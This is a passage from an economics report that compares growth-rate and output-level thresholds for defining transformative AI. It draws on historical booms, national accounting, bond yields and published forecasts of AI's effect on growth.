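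Most of Guyana's growth came from oil. According to the IMF, crude production rose 58%, from 142 million barrels in 2023 to 225 million in 2024, while the economy outside oil grew by about 13%. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reports that the Inter-American Development Bank found mining and quarrying had grown from 51% of the economy in 2021 to 79%. Growth then fell as fewer new wells started producing. *Guyana*, a country profile by Catalonia's trade agency ACCIÓ, reproduces IMF estimates of 43.6% growth in 2024, 10.3% in 2025, 23% in 2026 and 13.3% by 2028.

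Guyana would be a false positive for a level threshold as well as a rate threshold. If those estimates are right, its output in 2028 will be nearly six times what it was in 2021, far above any plausible path without oil. The boom pays for roads and schools, but it spread no new way of producing things beyond Guyana, and it will fade when the oil fields run down. Most definitions of explosive growth exclude such cases by referring to the whole world. Guyana's economy is about 0.02% of GWP, so doubling it would raise GWP by only about 0.02%.

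Recoveries are a clearer case of fast growth for a temporary reason. Iraq's output fell by more than a third in 2003, the year of the invasion, and rose by about half in 2004, returning to roughly its earlier level. US GDP grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, as businesses reopened after the first pandemic closures, although output for the year as a whole fell. Erdil and Besiroglu's rule excludes both cases because it compares output with its past peak. An output multiple also excludes them if its baseline continues the path from before the disaster. If the baseline starts at the bottom of the slump, a recovery could pass the threshold.

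Level thresholds can also give false alarms. After the Black Death, English wages rose because fewer people shared the land, not because productivity grew. The gain was slow to disappear. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that, before industrialisation, the population took more than a century to recover half of its losses to plague. During that century, the death of half the population could have pushed income per person past a threshold, but it would not have pushed total output past one.

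### Catching up

South Korea and China are harder cases for rate thresholds, because most people would say both countries were transformed. Lucas put South Korea's growth in income per person at 7% a year between 1960 and 1980, enough to double income every ten years. China's total output grew by close to 10% a year for about three decades after its market reforms began in 1978. Neither country came near 30%. Growth has since slowed to about 2% a year or less in South Korea and to roughly half its earlier pace in China.

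Growth in these countries slowed largely because they had been catching up. A country that starts far behind can import machines and methods that other countries spent a century developing, and move people from farms into factories, but it can do each only once. In the terms used here, catch-up growth is a level effect that takes decades to complete.

The gain over a country's baseline can still be very large. If South Korean incomes would otherwise have grown 2% a year, growth of 7% would have brought them to three times that baseline in 23 years. If China would otherwise have grown 3% a year, thirty years at 10% left its output about seven times as high. These baselines are guesses, but no reasonable guess would make the gains small. The two countries are probably the best historical argument for level thresholds, because people's lives were changed by the higher incomes they reached, which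 lasted after growth slowed.

### The American boom of 1995 to 2004

An observer in Seoul in 1980 could not have known from the growth figures alone when the boom would end. This problem is better documented in the United States, where economists argued about a productivity boom while it was happening and tested for a change of trend with the data they had.

US business output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995 (Fernald and Wang 2015, *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth*). It grew 3.22% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.33% a year from 2004 to 2015, according to *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* The faster growth after 1995 therefore left output per hour about 16% above its old trend by 2004.

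That is far below a level threshold of 3, but the boom just meets one of the published rate thresholds, growth three to five times as fast, if the baseline is 1974–95. *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (Matthes and Seitelman, 2020) reports TFP growth of 0.6% a year for that period and 2% for 1996–2004, a 3.3-fold rise. But TFP had also grown 2% a year from 1947 to 1973, so growth in the boom was only about 1.5 times the 1947–95 average.

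In 2000 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that people looking back from 2010 might see a once-in-a-century acceleration of innovation or another speculative bubble. Economists were divided too. Robert Gordon attributed about half of the acceleration in productivity growth to the business cycle and much of the rest to the technology industry. Kevin Stiroh found that the gains had spread beyond that industry to others that used computers.

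The argument was hard to settle from the data because productivity growth is so erratic. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, put its average since the war at 2.2% a year, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points from quarter to quarter. Suppose the trend rises by 1.6 points, about the size of the change they later estimated, and each quarter is an independent reading. The average of n quarters has a standard error of 3.9 ÷ √n, so the rise reaches twice the standard error only after about 24 quarters, or six years of a boom that lasted nine.

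Kahn and Rich tried to shorten the wait by using more than one series. In standard growth theory, consumption and pay, each divided by hours worked, follow the same long-run trend as output per hour. A temporary swing in one series is less likely to show up in all three. They assumed that trend growth switches between a high and a low rate, without specifying when, and calculated the probability of each rate at every date. Productivity data alone did not show a switch in the 1990s. Adding the other series gave strong evidence of one, but only once they had data up to the end of 1999.

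Kahn and Rich checked this more formally in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (November 2006), rerunning the model on the figures available each August from 1993 onwards, before later revisions. They dated the switch to high growth to 1997. The probability of high growth rose distinctly in the 1998 data, and by 1999 it was almost the same as in hindsight. Most economists accepted the new trend only during the 2001 recession, when productivity kept growing.

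This is a good result, but Kahn and Rich built their model after the acceleration had happened. The slowdown was a fairer test, and the model did much worse. From the third quarter of 2005 it showed some risk of a return to low growth. New data then raised the figures for pay, and the warning disappeared. Kahn and Rich called it a "false alarm" and put the latest probability of low growth below 5%. But they later dated the start of the slowdown to 2004.

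Kahn and Rich (2011), in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*, report that between June and August 2007 the model shifted to a high probability that growth had been low since 2004, mainly because revisions had lowered growth for the previous three years. This first clear signal came three years after the slowdown began. After the financial crisis hit, official figures showed productivity growing more than 6% in 2009, and the model's signal became unclear again. In June 2011 it put the probability of low growth at only about 40%. Two months later, after another round of downward revisions, the probability was 90%, and the signal was clear again four years after it first appeared.

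Experts who studied the sources of growth did no better. In December 2004 Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh forecast productivity growth of 2.6% a year for the next decade, up from the 2.2% they had projected in 2002. The New York Fed's *Will the U.S. Productivity Resurgence Continue?* (2004) summarises their view that there was little evidence the resurgence was over. In fact it had already ended, and growth over the next decade was about half what they forecast. By April 2007, the San Francisco Fed was asking in an Economic Letter whether nearly three years of slow growth were a pause in the boom or a return to the old trend.

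Most economists now say that it was a return to the old trend. *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (Fernald 2014) tested for breaks in average growth without fixing their dates in advance, as *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) had done for US manufacturing productivity. Fernald found statistically significant breaks at both ends of the boom, but their dates were vague even with a decade of hindsight. The boom started in 1995 or 1997 and ended in 2003 or 2006, depending on whether output is measured by spending or by income.

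Fernald's stronger evidence is that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. The bubbles of the 2000s in housing, finance and natural resources cannot explain it, because the other three quarters of the economy slowed even more. Industries that relied heavily on computers slowed in all 50 states, though not in the District of Columbia, while other industries slowed in only 35 of those 51 places.

 

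An earlier draft of the paper describes the boom as "a drawn-out level effect". Retailers, for example, used computers to reorganise how they managed stock and suppliers, and further gains were smaller after that. In Fernald's account, the open question during the boom was the size of the total gain.

Growth figures were a poor guide to that question, and for a while they were misleading, because productivity growth looked strongest just as firms were investing less in future gains. In the late 1990s, firms put a lot of effort into reorganising around computers, and statisticians do not count that work as output. When this investment fell after 2000, people went back to producing things that statisticians do count, and measured productivity surged. One study that Fernald cites attributes about two thirds of the further acceleration after 2000 to this shift.

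A much larger acceleration would be easier to detect. By the same rough calculation, a rise of three percentage points in trend growth would stand out from the noise in under two years, and a rise of ten points in a single quarter. But a bigger jump would not show whether the faster growth would last, because a level effect and a growth effect can produce identical figures until the level effect runs out. Matthes and Seitelman find that periods of high or low productivity growth have lasted about 15 years on average, and in January 2025 the Cleveland Fed put the odds of a new high-growth period at only 41%. A definition that required faster growth to last five years would have counted the computer boom as lasting, while one that required ten years would have excluded it, but only after a decade.

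## Does it matter whether output or consumption is measured?

It matters because AI could multiply output years before people consume much more. New data centres, chips and robots count as output but not as consumption. Suppose an economy without AI would produce 100, of which people would consume 80 and invest 20. If AI doubles output and all the extra output goes into building machines, the output multiple is 2, but the consumption multiple is still 1.

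An economy can pass a growth-rate threshold by consuming less. In an earlier example, the existing machines could build half their own number in a year, people reinvested 20% of output, and the economy grew 10% a year. If people reinvested 60% instead, the same machines would give 30% growth. Consumption would immediately fall by half and take just over four years to catch up with its original path. After twenty years, it would be 14 times as high as on that path. A boom in building machines mostly delays consumption, so an economy undergoing the same transformation tends to pass a consumption threshold later than an output threshold.

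Some of the present investment boom may not add to output. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that surging investment in data centres is pushing US interest rates up, but that lower housing investment is offsetting the effect for now. If so, total investment has risen by less than data-centre spending.

### When consumer goods still need people

The gap can also be permanent. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build more machines without human labour, but making consumer goods still takes people. Consumption is

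C = (capital used for consumer goods)^α × labour^(1−α)

If the number of workers doesn't change, consumption grows only α times as fast as the stock of machines. Suppose α is one third and 60% of the machines build other machines, which makes the stock grow 30% a year. Consumption then grows about 9% a year, while real GDP, which covers both machines and consumer goods, grows about 16%. After twenty years the economy has 190 times as many machines, but people consume less than six times as much as at the start.

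Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on the special assumption that workers' share of the income from consumer goods never changes. If machines are a worse substitute for people than this assumption implies, consumption hits a ceiling like the one described earlier for an economy in which only machines improve. GDP growth would fade too, because machines that add almost nothing to consumption would be worth almost nothing.

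The resources that AI systems use do not count as consumption under present accounting rules. Statisticians treat a household's AI subscription as consumption, the data centre behind it as investment, and the electricity as a cost of providing the service. If most of the world's chips and power stations ended up serving AI systems' own purposes, building them would raise output, possibly past a threshold, without raising consumption. Statisticians might count AI systems as consumers if the systems could own property and spend money. That would raise total consumption, but it would also add the systems to the population, so consumption per person might fall.

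### How new goods can slow measured growth

Both output and consumption are totals of very different things, and statisticians need a way to add them up. Most rich countries use *chain-weighting*. Real growth in a year is the average growth of all the quantities produced, with each good weighted by its share of spending at the time:

growth = the sum, over all goods, of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

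A good that takes 20% of spending and grows 1% adds 0.2 percentage points to total growth. Statisticians then update the shares and multiply the yearly growth factors together to get a level.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that this method can stop real GDP from tracking anything people would call prosperity. In his example, the economy at first produces only food, and the quantity grows 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and once there are a fair number of performances, their quantity grows 1% a year. There is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy either good, so as food becomes abundant, people value additional food less and spend a growing share of their money on music. When music accounts for half of spending, measured growth is 3%. When it accounts for 90%, growth is 1.4%, and it keeps falling towards 1%. Yet people have as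 much food as they would have without the quartets, and they have the music as well.

By the same arithmetic, measured growth can stay low while productive capacity grows explosively. Suppose automation doubles the quantity of every existing good each year and also makes possible new goods that soon take 98% of spending but grow only 1% a year. Measured growth is then 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 3%. It can stay near 3% for a long time if the price people will pay for another unit of an old good halves each time its quantity doubles, because total spending on the old goods then hardly changes. Banning the new goods would raise measured growth to 100%, even though it would make everyone worse off.

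This only happens if new goods grow more slowly than old ones, and some new goods, like semiconductors, have grown much faster. Trammell gives two reasons why a wider range of goods might still slow growth. First, researchers divide their effort among more goods, so each improves more slowly. Second, where producers learn by doing, they may learn slowly at first because they make little of an expensive new product.

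He also suggests that something like this has been going on for a long time. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are now free and unlimited, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In one of his models, each good eventually becomes free and unlimited, yet measured growth never changes, because by then people have moved their spending to goods that are still scarce. He tentatively guesses that this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

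Trammell still considers explosive GDP growth entirely possible after full automation, since robots could speed up the production of new goods as well as old ones. But the argument does mean that if growth stayed below a 30% threshold, that would be weak evidence that nothing dramatic had happened.

### Does a level threshold escape the problem?

A level threshold has the same problem, arguably to a worse degree. If chain-weighting understates growth for twenty years, the measured level at the end is too low by the accumulated amount. Trammell accepts that real GDP tracks prosperity well across countries at one time, or within one country over time, but he objects to using it to compare different courses that technology might take. An output multiple makes that kind of comparison, between a world with AI and a world without it. If AI had invented the string quartet in his example, the output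 multiple would have fallen below 1 and kept falling.

Even the order in which goods become abundant can change the measured level of real consumption. Suppose people spend 90% of their money on food and 10% on music, but split it evenly once they have twice as much food. For simplicity, assume the shares change only between steps. If food doubles first, real consumption rises by a factor of 2^0.9, then by 2^0.5 when music doubles, for a total of 2.64. If music doubles first, the factors are 2^0.1 and 2^0.9, for a total of 2. Both economies end up with twice as much food and music, but the measured level is about a third higher in the first.

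Chain-weighting avoids these contradictions if everyone has the same tastes and would divide a large budget in the same proportions as a small one. This condition fails in practice because the poor spend a much larger share of their income on food than the rich do. The distortion is probably small over a few years, while people keep buying roughly the same things, but it could be enormous over the changes that full automation might bring. Trammell notes that 25 years of growth at 30% would multiply real GDP almost a thousandfold, and that nobody knows what people that rich would want to buy.

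Using fixed weights from a base year would remove the dependence on order but give absurd results. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at last year's prices would be enormous, although people would have little use for most of the juice. Trammell thinks no single index is enough and would track different quantities for different questions, such as energy use to measure how fast people are using up natural resources.

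Free services are also undercounted in both output and consumption. A service with a price of zero has no share of spending, so it adds nothing to measured growth however much people use it. If a free AI tutor replaces a paid one, the paid lessons disappear from the statistics and the free ones aren't counted, though people may spend the savings on something else. Paid products can be undercounted too, if they are introduced at a price far below what buyers would have been willing to pay.

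In their GDP-B project, Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to fill this gap by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product. Trammell thinks a perfect survey of this kind would solve the problem of undercounted new goods. It wouldn't solve the string quartet problem, because in his example the quartets at first cost just enough that nobody buys any, so there is no unmeasured benefit for a survey to find.

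### Why interest rates depend on a level

Bond prices also offer a way to measure the consumption investors expect. People who expect to be richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer savers a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation).

The size of the effect follows from a condition that Trammell and Korinek use in their analysis of saving. Suppose someone decides whether to save one more dollar for T years. At the best level of saving, the dollar is worth as much to them spent now as saved:

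C_0^(−η) = e^(−δT) × e^(rT) × C_T^(−η)

C_0 is consumption today, C_T is consumption in year T, and r is the yearly real interest rate on a T-year loan. Impatience is δ, and η is the percentage by which an extra dollar loses value to people when their consumption rises 1%. The left side is the value of spending the dollar today. On the right, the dollar has grown by a factor of e^(rT), but it is worth less because it comes later and because its owner is richer. Solving for r gives

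r = δ + η × ln(C_T/C_0) / T

The formula includes consumption only at the start and end of the period, so a sudden jump and steady growth that reach the same level by year T give the same T-year interest rate.

The three economies from the start of the report show how this works. A grows 2% a year, B triples its output relative to A within five years and then grows 2%, and C grows 4% throughout. If consumption moves with output, δ is 1% and η is 1, their real interest rates are:

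| Length of loan | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.0% | 25.0% | 4.9% |
| 10 years | 3.0% | 14.0% | 4.9% |
| 30 years | 3.0% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| 57 years | 3.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

B and C reach the same level after about 57 years, so their rates on 57-year loans match. Someone who also compared the rates on shorter loans could still tell a jump from steady growth.

The formula can also be applied to a level threshold. If people expect consumption in year T to be M times its baseline level, the T-year rate is higher than on the baseline path by η × ln M ÷ T. With η at 1, an expected multiple of 3 in thirty years adds about 3.7 percentage points to the thirty-year rate, and a multiple of 10 adds about 7.7.

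### What bond markets expect

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using long-term real interest rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. It defines transformative AI as AI that either raises world GDP growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Both prospects should raise interest rates, in the case of extinction because people who expect to die have little reason to save. A high interest rate could therefore mean that people expect either a very good future or a very bad one.

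Chow and colleagues calculate that, with δ at 1% and η at 1, 1% growth per person implies a real interest rate of 2%, and 30% growth implies a rate of 31%. The 31% rate applies only if the fast growth lasts for the whole life of the loan. If investors expected 1% growth for 25 years and 30% growth for the next five, the thirty-year rate would be about 6%. Although Chow and colleagues define transformative AI by growth, their test depends on how much richer people will be by the time a bond pays out.

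They checked whether real rates rise with expected growth, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about half a point. Growth expectations explained only a small part of the movement in rates, at most 10% when they compared changes. The data include no growth rates close to 30%, but if the average response held at such rates, η would be about a half and real rates would rise half as much as in the examples above.

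In the essay that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low real rates on thirty- to fifty-year bonds that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Real rates have since risen. The asset manager State Street puts the yield on ten-year inflation-linked US bonds at about 1.9%, the highest in nearly two decades, but that is still close to what the formula gives for ordinary growth. If consumption were certain to triple relative to the baseline within ten years, the yield would be 11 percentage points higher.

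But investors may be uncertain, and the test is insensitive to moderate probabilities. With η at 1, a 10% chance of that tripling would add only 0.7 percentage points to the ten-year rate. A 10% chance of unlimited wealth would add only about 1.1 points, because the bond would still be worth buying for the other 90% of cases. The thirty-year rate would rise by only about 0.2 and 0.35 points respectively, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary movements in interest rates.

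Risk weakens the signal further, since people who are unsure how rich they will be save more as a precaution. Wachter and Wachter estimate the growth that would justify technology companies' spending on AI, and get an expected long-term rate of about 7% a year. If growth would otherwise be 2%, interest rates would rise by about five percentage points under the simple formula. They find an increase of only about half a point, because the growth they infer is so uncertain.

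Unequal gains could even make interest rates fall as growth rises. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the summary of a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. In this kind of model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less, even though total consumption is rising fast. New goods can also break the link between consumption growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if new products keep an extra dollar as valuable as before, people have no reason to save less, however much measured consumption grows.

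### Bond yields when new models come out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) study how yields move when AI news arrives. The current version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The paper defines transformative AI as AI with "a large and sustained impact on living standards", which gives no number but is closer to a level threshold than most definitions.

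The study tracks yields on US government bonds from 30 trading days before each model release to 30 trading days after it. It then repeats the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to estimate how often such large movements would occur by chance. Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outsiders had already tried some of the models.

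Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by whether the median forecast for general AI on the prediction site Metaculus moved earlier around the release (17 releases) or later (13 releases). Yields fell mainly around the first group and showed no clear movement around the second. After a correction for testing many maturities at once, the probability of a movement that large by chance was 4% for the first group, and 0.7% in a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side. A different test, which makes weaker assumptions about the timing of releases, gave 12% and 3% for the same two windows. The result is fairly strong for so few events, but it depends on the window.

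The direction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues would predict if good news about AI meant faster growth. In the simplest model, with η at 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, which would leave consumption about 1.5% lower after thirty years. Alternatively, it lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. Over all 30 releases, the reductions in expected growth add up to 1.47 percentage points, most of a normal growth rate. Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

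Changes in the probability of either extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation. Both outcomes would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless to their owners, so these changes shouldn't affect the price of one type of bond relative to the other. But that relative price did move at longer maturities.

Several of the other explanations allow expected output to rise while yields fall. Gains may go to people who own risky assets, as in Maresca's model, or to wealthy households that save most of what they gain, which lowers interest rates. Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in the price of insurance against a US default, which mostly moved no more than it did around random dates.

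The kind of model released may matter too. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extended the analysis and found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors seem to react to AI news, but Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot show whether investors expect consumption to grow faster or more slowly.

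## What do current forecasts imply under each kind of threshold?

Most current forecasts meet neither kind of threshold. In the few that come close, output usually reaches three times its baseline path several years before growth reaches 30%, because growth rises gradually and the gains accumulate in the meantime.

### Estimates that assumed the AI of 2023

The lowest well-known estimate is Daron Acemoglu's, from 2024. He estimated that AI would take over just under 5% of the economy's work within ten years and cut the cost of that work by about 15%. Multiplying the two gives TFP about 0.7% higher after a decade, or 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year.

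Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his inputs the same year and got a much larger estimate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. That would leave TFP 5–14% higher after ten years, and output 8–21% higher once capital had adjusted. Aghion and Bunel expected the boost to fade unless AI also took over producing new ideas, so their forecast is of a level effect.

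Both estimates relied on ratings of what GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could do. A task counted if the model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time needed to do it. AI can now do much more by itself. Charles Jones noted in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. Acemoglu's estimate was low partly because AI could not yet do many of these tasks reliably, and that reason is weaker now. His other reason was that many of the tasks are worth little, and better AI doesn't change that.

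The OECD has updated its estimates twice since 2024. Its first paper, *Miracle or Myth*, estimated that AI would add 0.4–0.9 points a year to labour productivity growth. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) then adapted Acemoglu's method to individual industries and considered slow, medium and fast adoption. The full version of that work, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, gives 0.4–1.3 points for the countries most exposed to AI. The newest paper, *AI meets trade* (2026), accounts for imports and exports. In its central scenario, AI adds 0.1–0.95 points a year to income per person, depending on the country.

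The OECD's top figure of 1.3 points assumes that AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and becomes more capable. Ten years of this extra growth would raise output per worker by only about 14%. However, G7 labour productivity grew by just 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD figure quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), so adding 1.3 points would slightly more than triple the growth rate. A threshold of three times past growth would therefore count a 14% gain as transformative if it were based on labour productivity in that unusually slow decade.

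### What economists expect from much better AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records, and 401 members of the public. They asked respondents to suppose a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. In this scenario, robots can work in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave it a 14% chance.

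If the scenario happened, the median economist expected US growth of 3.3% a year in 2025–29 and 3.5% in 2045–49, while the median AI specialist expected 5.3% in the later period. Without assuming any scenario, economists expected 2.5% in both periods.

The survey's rapid scenario would nearly meet several definitions based on what machines can do, but the economists' median forecast is far below a growth-rate threshold. They expect TFP growth of 2.5% a year by 2050, about two and a half times its recent rate, which also falls short of the three to five times that Brynjolfsson and colleagues require. The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies take decades to spread. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

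The gain in level looks larger, but its size depends on the baseline. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, puts GDP in 2050 at $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario, 25% above the $43.7 trillion in the economists' overall forecast. But the overall forecast already includes the AI progress they expect. Government and private forecasters typically predict growth of about 2% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Compared with that path, GDP in 2050 in the rapid scenario would be about 1.5 times as large on the economists' figures and 1.9 times on the AI specialists'. If growth then continued at the same pace, output would reach three times this baseline in about 2091 on the economists' figures and 2063 on the specialists'.

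These medians are very uncertain. Under rapid progress, the economists' typical 80% range for growth in 2045–49 is 1% to 7%. When Karger and colleagues combined everyone's ranges, they capped growth at 10%, and the AI specialists' 90th percentile reached the cap. The combined results therefore can't show how much probability anyone gave to 30% growth. They also found that people disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

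Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited to take the survey finished it. The economists who finished were younger and less often cited than those invited, but weighting the answers to correct for differences in experience and location changed the results little.

### Growth of 15% by 2030

The fastest near-term growth in any of these economists' scenarios is in a September 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues for Anthropic's research institute. In its modest scenario, people use AI for 4% of the economy's work in 2030, and AI makes that work about 35% more productive. In the substantial scenario, they use it for 12% of work and productivity in that work rises 57%. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 30% of all work, more than doubles the productivity of that work, and does nine tenths of it without a worker. US growth in 2030 is 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year in the three scenarios, respectively,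 compared with 2% without AI.

Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how much people expect from the technology. The starting point for all three scenarios also comes partly from records of how people use its model, Claude. Korinek and colleagues were cautious with some of this data, and assume that AI's current productivity gain is about a quarter (in logarithms) of the gain estimated from conversations with Claude. They give no probabilities and say the scenarios are not predictions.

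They also match each scenario to published forecasts, but one match is poor. They place the Penn Wharton Budget Model with the substantial scenario, in which GDP is 8.3% above its no-AI path by 2030. But Karger and colleagues report that Arnon used that model to project a gain of only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, much closer to the modest scenario.

The extreme scenario meets only one of four thresholds. Its TFP growth rises from 1% to 7.3% a year, easily passing the test Korinek helped write, which requires three to five times the historical average. Output growth reaches almost eight times its old rate, which is short of a tenfold threshold and about half of the 30% needed for explosive growth. GDP is 32% above its no-AI path, far below the threshold of three times that path.

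If growth of 15.4% continued after 2030, output would reach three times its baseline in early 2036, but the model gives little reason to expect this. AI can affect only cognitive work there, and less of that work remains to automate as AI takes over more of it. Faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. The boom is therefore mostly a one-time rise in the level of output, which is still under way when the scenario ends. Korinek and colleagues left out advances in robotics and some of the ways research and automation speed each other up, so growth might last longer than their model suggests.

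A consumption threshold would be even harder to meet. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% above its no-AI path. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so building the extra machines and data centres takes investment worth nearly two years of GDP. The scenario diverges from the no-AI path almost entirely after 2027, and the extra output by 2030 adds up to well under one year's GDP. Unless foreigners paid for most of the investment, Americans would have to consume much less than without AI.

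Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more new capital than past saving rates would allow, partly because companies can raise money for computing worldwide. If capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP in 2030 is 21% above its no-AI path instead of 32%.

They also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and ran the answers through the model. The median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030 and GDP 8.6% above its no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario. But about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

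A 2024 scenario by Korinek goes further. Karger and colleagues describe it as an economy where AI is better than most workers and productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse. Growth of 18% a year would not meet the 30% threshold, but in less than eight years it would raise output to three times what it would have been with 2% growth.

### If the whole economy improved like computing

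Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures with their model of bottlenecks. In the first, automation continues as it has since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% to about 2.5% by the 2060s or 2070s, and the fastest rate marked on their chart is 2.9%. Income in 2060 is 13% above its initial trend. These numbers have changed little between versions. The January 2026 draft put the 2060 gain at 19%, the March draft at 13%, and Jones's slides of 1 May at about 15%.

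In the second future, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computing, and the results vary much more. The slides show growth of 13% and a 23.5-fold gain in income per person, but these figures are for different years. The charts start in 2020 with growth at 4.7%, and the next two marked rates are 7.3% and 13%. If those are the rates for 2030 and 2040, income should be about 1.5 times its trend in 2030 and a little over 3 times in 2040. The first two marked gains, 1.5 and 3.2, fit those years. Bayesian Investor also dates the 13% to 2040, citing a later version of the paper.

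Income then reaches the 23.5-fold gain in about 2050. To rise from 3.2-fold to 23.5-fold in ten years, it must grow by an average of 24% a year. Since growth starts that decade at 13% and keeps accelerating, it must pass 30% before 2050.

All of these gains are relative to a path that grows 2% a year from 2020. Much of that 2% already depends on continued automation, so the total gains from automation are larger than the charts show.

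The March draft gives lower figures for the same experiment. Growth is 4.2% at the start, 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and income is 2.4 times its trend in 2040 and 7.4 times in about 2050. In the May slides, starting growth is only half a percentage point higher, but the gain by 2050 is more than three times as large. The date when income reaches three times its trend changes much less, from about 2043 in the draft to 2039 in the slides. For an economy that keeps accelerating, it is easier to estimate when output will pass a given level than how high it will be in a given year.

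The dates are already too early in both versions. Growth in the simulated economy has been above 4% since 2020, while actual US GDP grew 2.2% in 2025. It makes more sense to count years from the break with the past, whenever that occurs. In the May version, income would triple relative to its trend about 19 years after the break, and growth would pass 30% within 30 years.

Bayesian Investor, who expects capable robots much sooner, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Even so, output might pass a level threshold before growth reaches 30%. If growth rose steadily from 2% in 2026 to 30% in 2040, output would reach triple its baseline in about 2037.

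### The forecasts side by side

The table gives each forecast's fastest growth and its output multiple. The last column gives the year when output would reach three times its baseline, and some of these years assume that the growth shown continues. Most of the forecasts cover only the United States, but the 30% threshold usually refers to the whole world, so the table makes that threshold look easier to meet than it is.

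| Forecast | What AI does | Fastest growth shown | Output multiple | 30% growth? | Three times baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Takes over just under 5% of work in ten years | 0.07 points extra (TFP) | 1.01 after ten years | No | No |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Similar abilities, larger gains | 0.5–1.3 points extra (TFP) | 1.08–1.21 after ten years | No | No |
| *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, 2025 | Spreads at one of three speeds | 0.4–1.3 points extra (labour productivity) | 1.04–1.14 after ten years | No | No |
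| *AI meets trade*, 2026 | Central scenario, with trade | 0.1–0.95 points extra (income per person) | 1.01–1.10 after ten years | No | No |
| Karger and colleagues, March 2026: economists overall | Whatever they think likely | 2.5% | 1.2 in 2050 | No | No |
| Economists, rapid progress | Surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% | 1.5 in 2050 | No | 2091 at that pace |
| AI specialists, rapid progress | The same | 5.3% | 1.9 in 2050 | No | 2063 at that pace |
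| Korinek and colleagues, September 2026: modest | Affects 4% of work in 2030 | 2.4% | 1.02 in 2030 | No | No |
| Substantial | Affects 12% of work | 5.4% | 1.08 in 2030 | No | 2060 at that pace |
| Extreme | Affects 30% of work | 15.4% | 1.32 in 2030 | No | 2036 at that pace |
| Korinek, 2024 | Does most jobs better than workers | Over 18% | Over 3 after eight years | No | Within eight years |
| Jones, May 2026: past patterns | Continues automation since 1950 | 3.0% | 1.15 in about 2060 | No | Not in the years marked |
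| Jones and Tonetti, March 2026: computing everywhere | Machines improve as in computing | 9.6% in 2040, then higher | 2.4 in 2040, 7.4 in about 2050 | 2050s | About 2043 |
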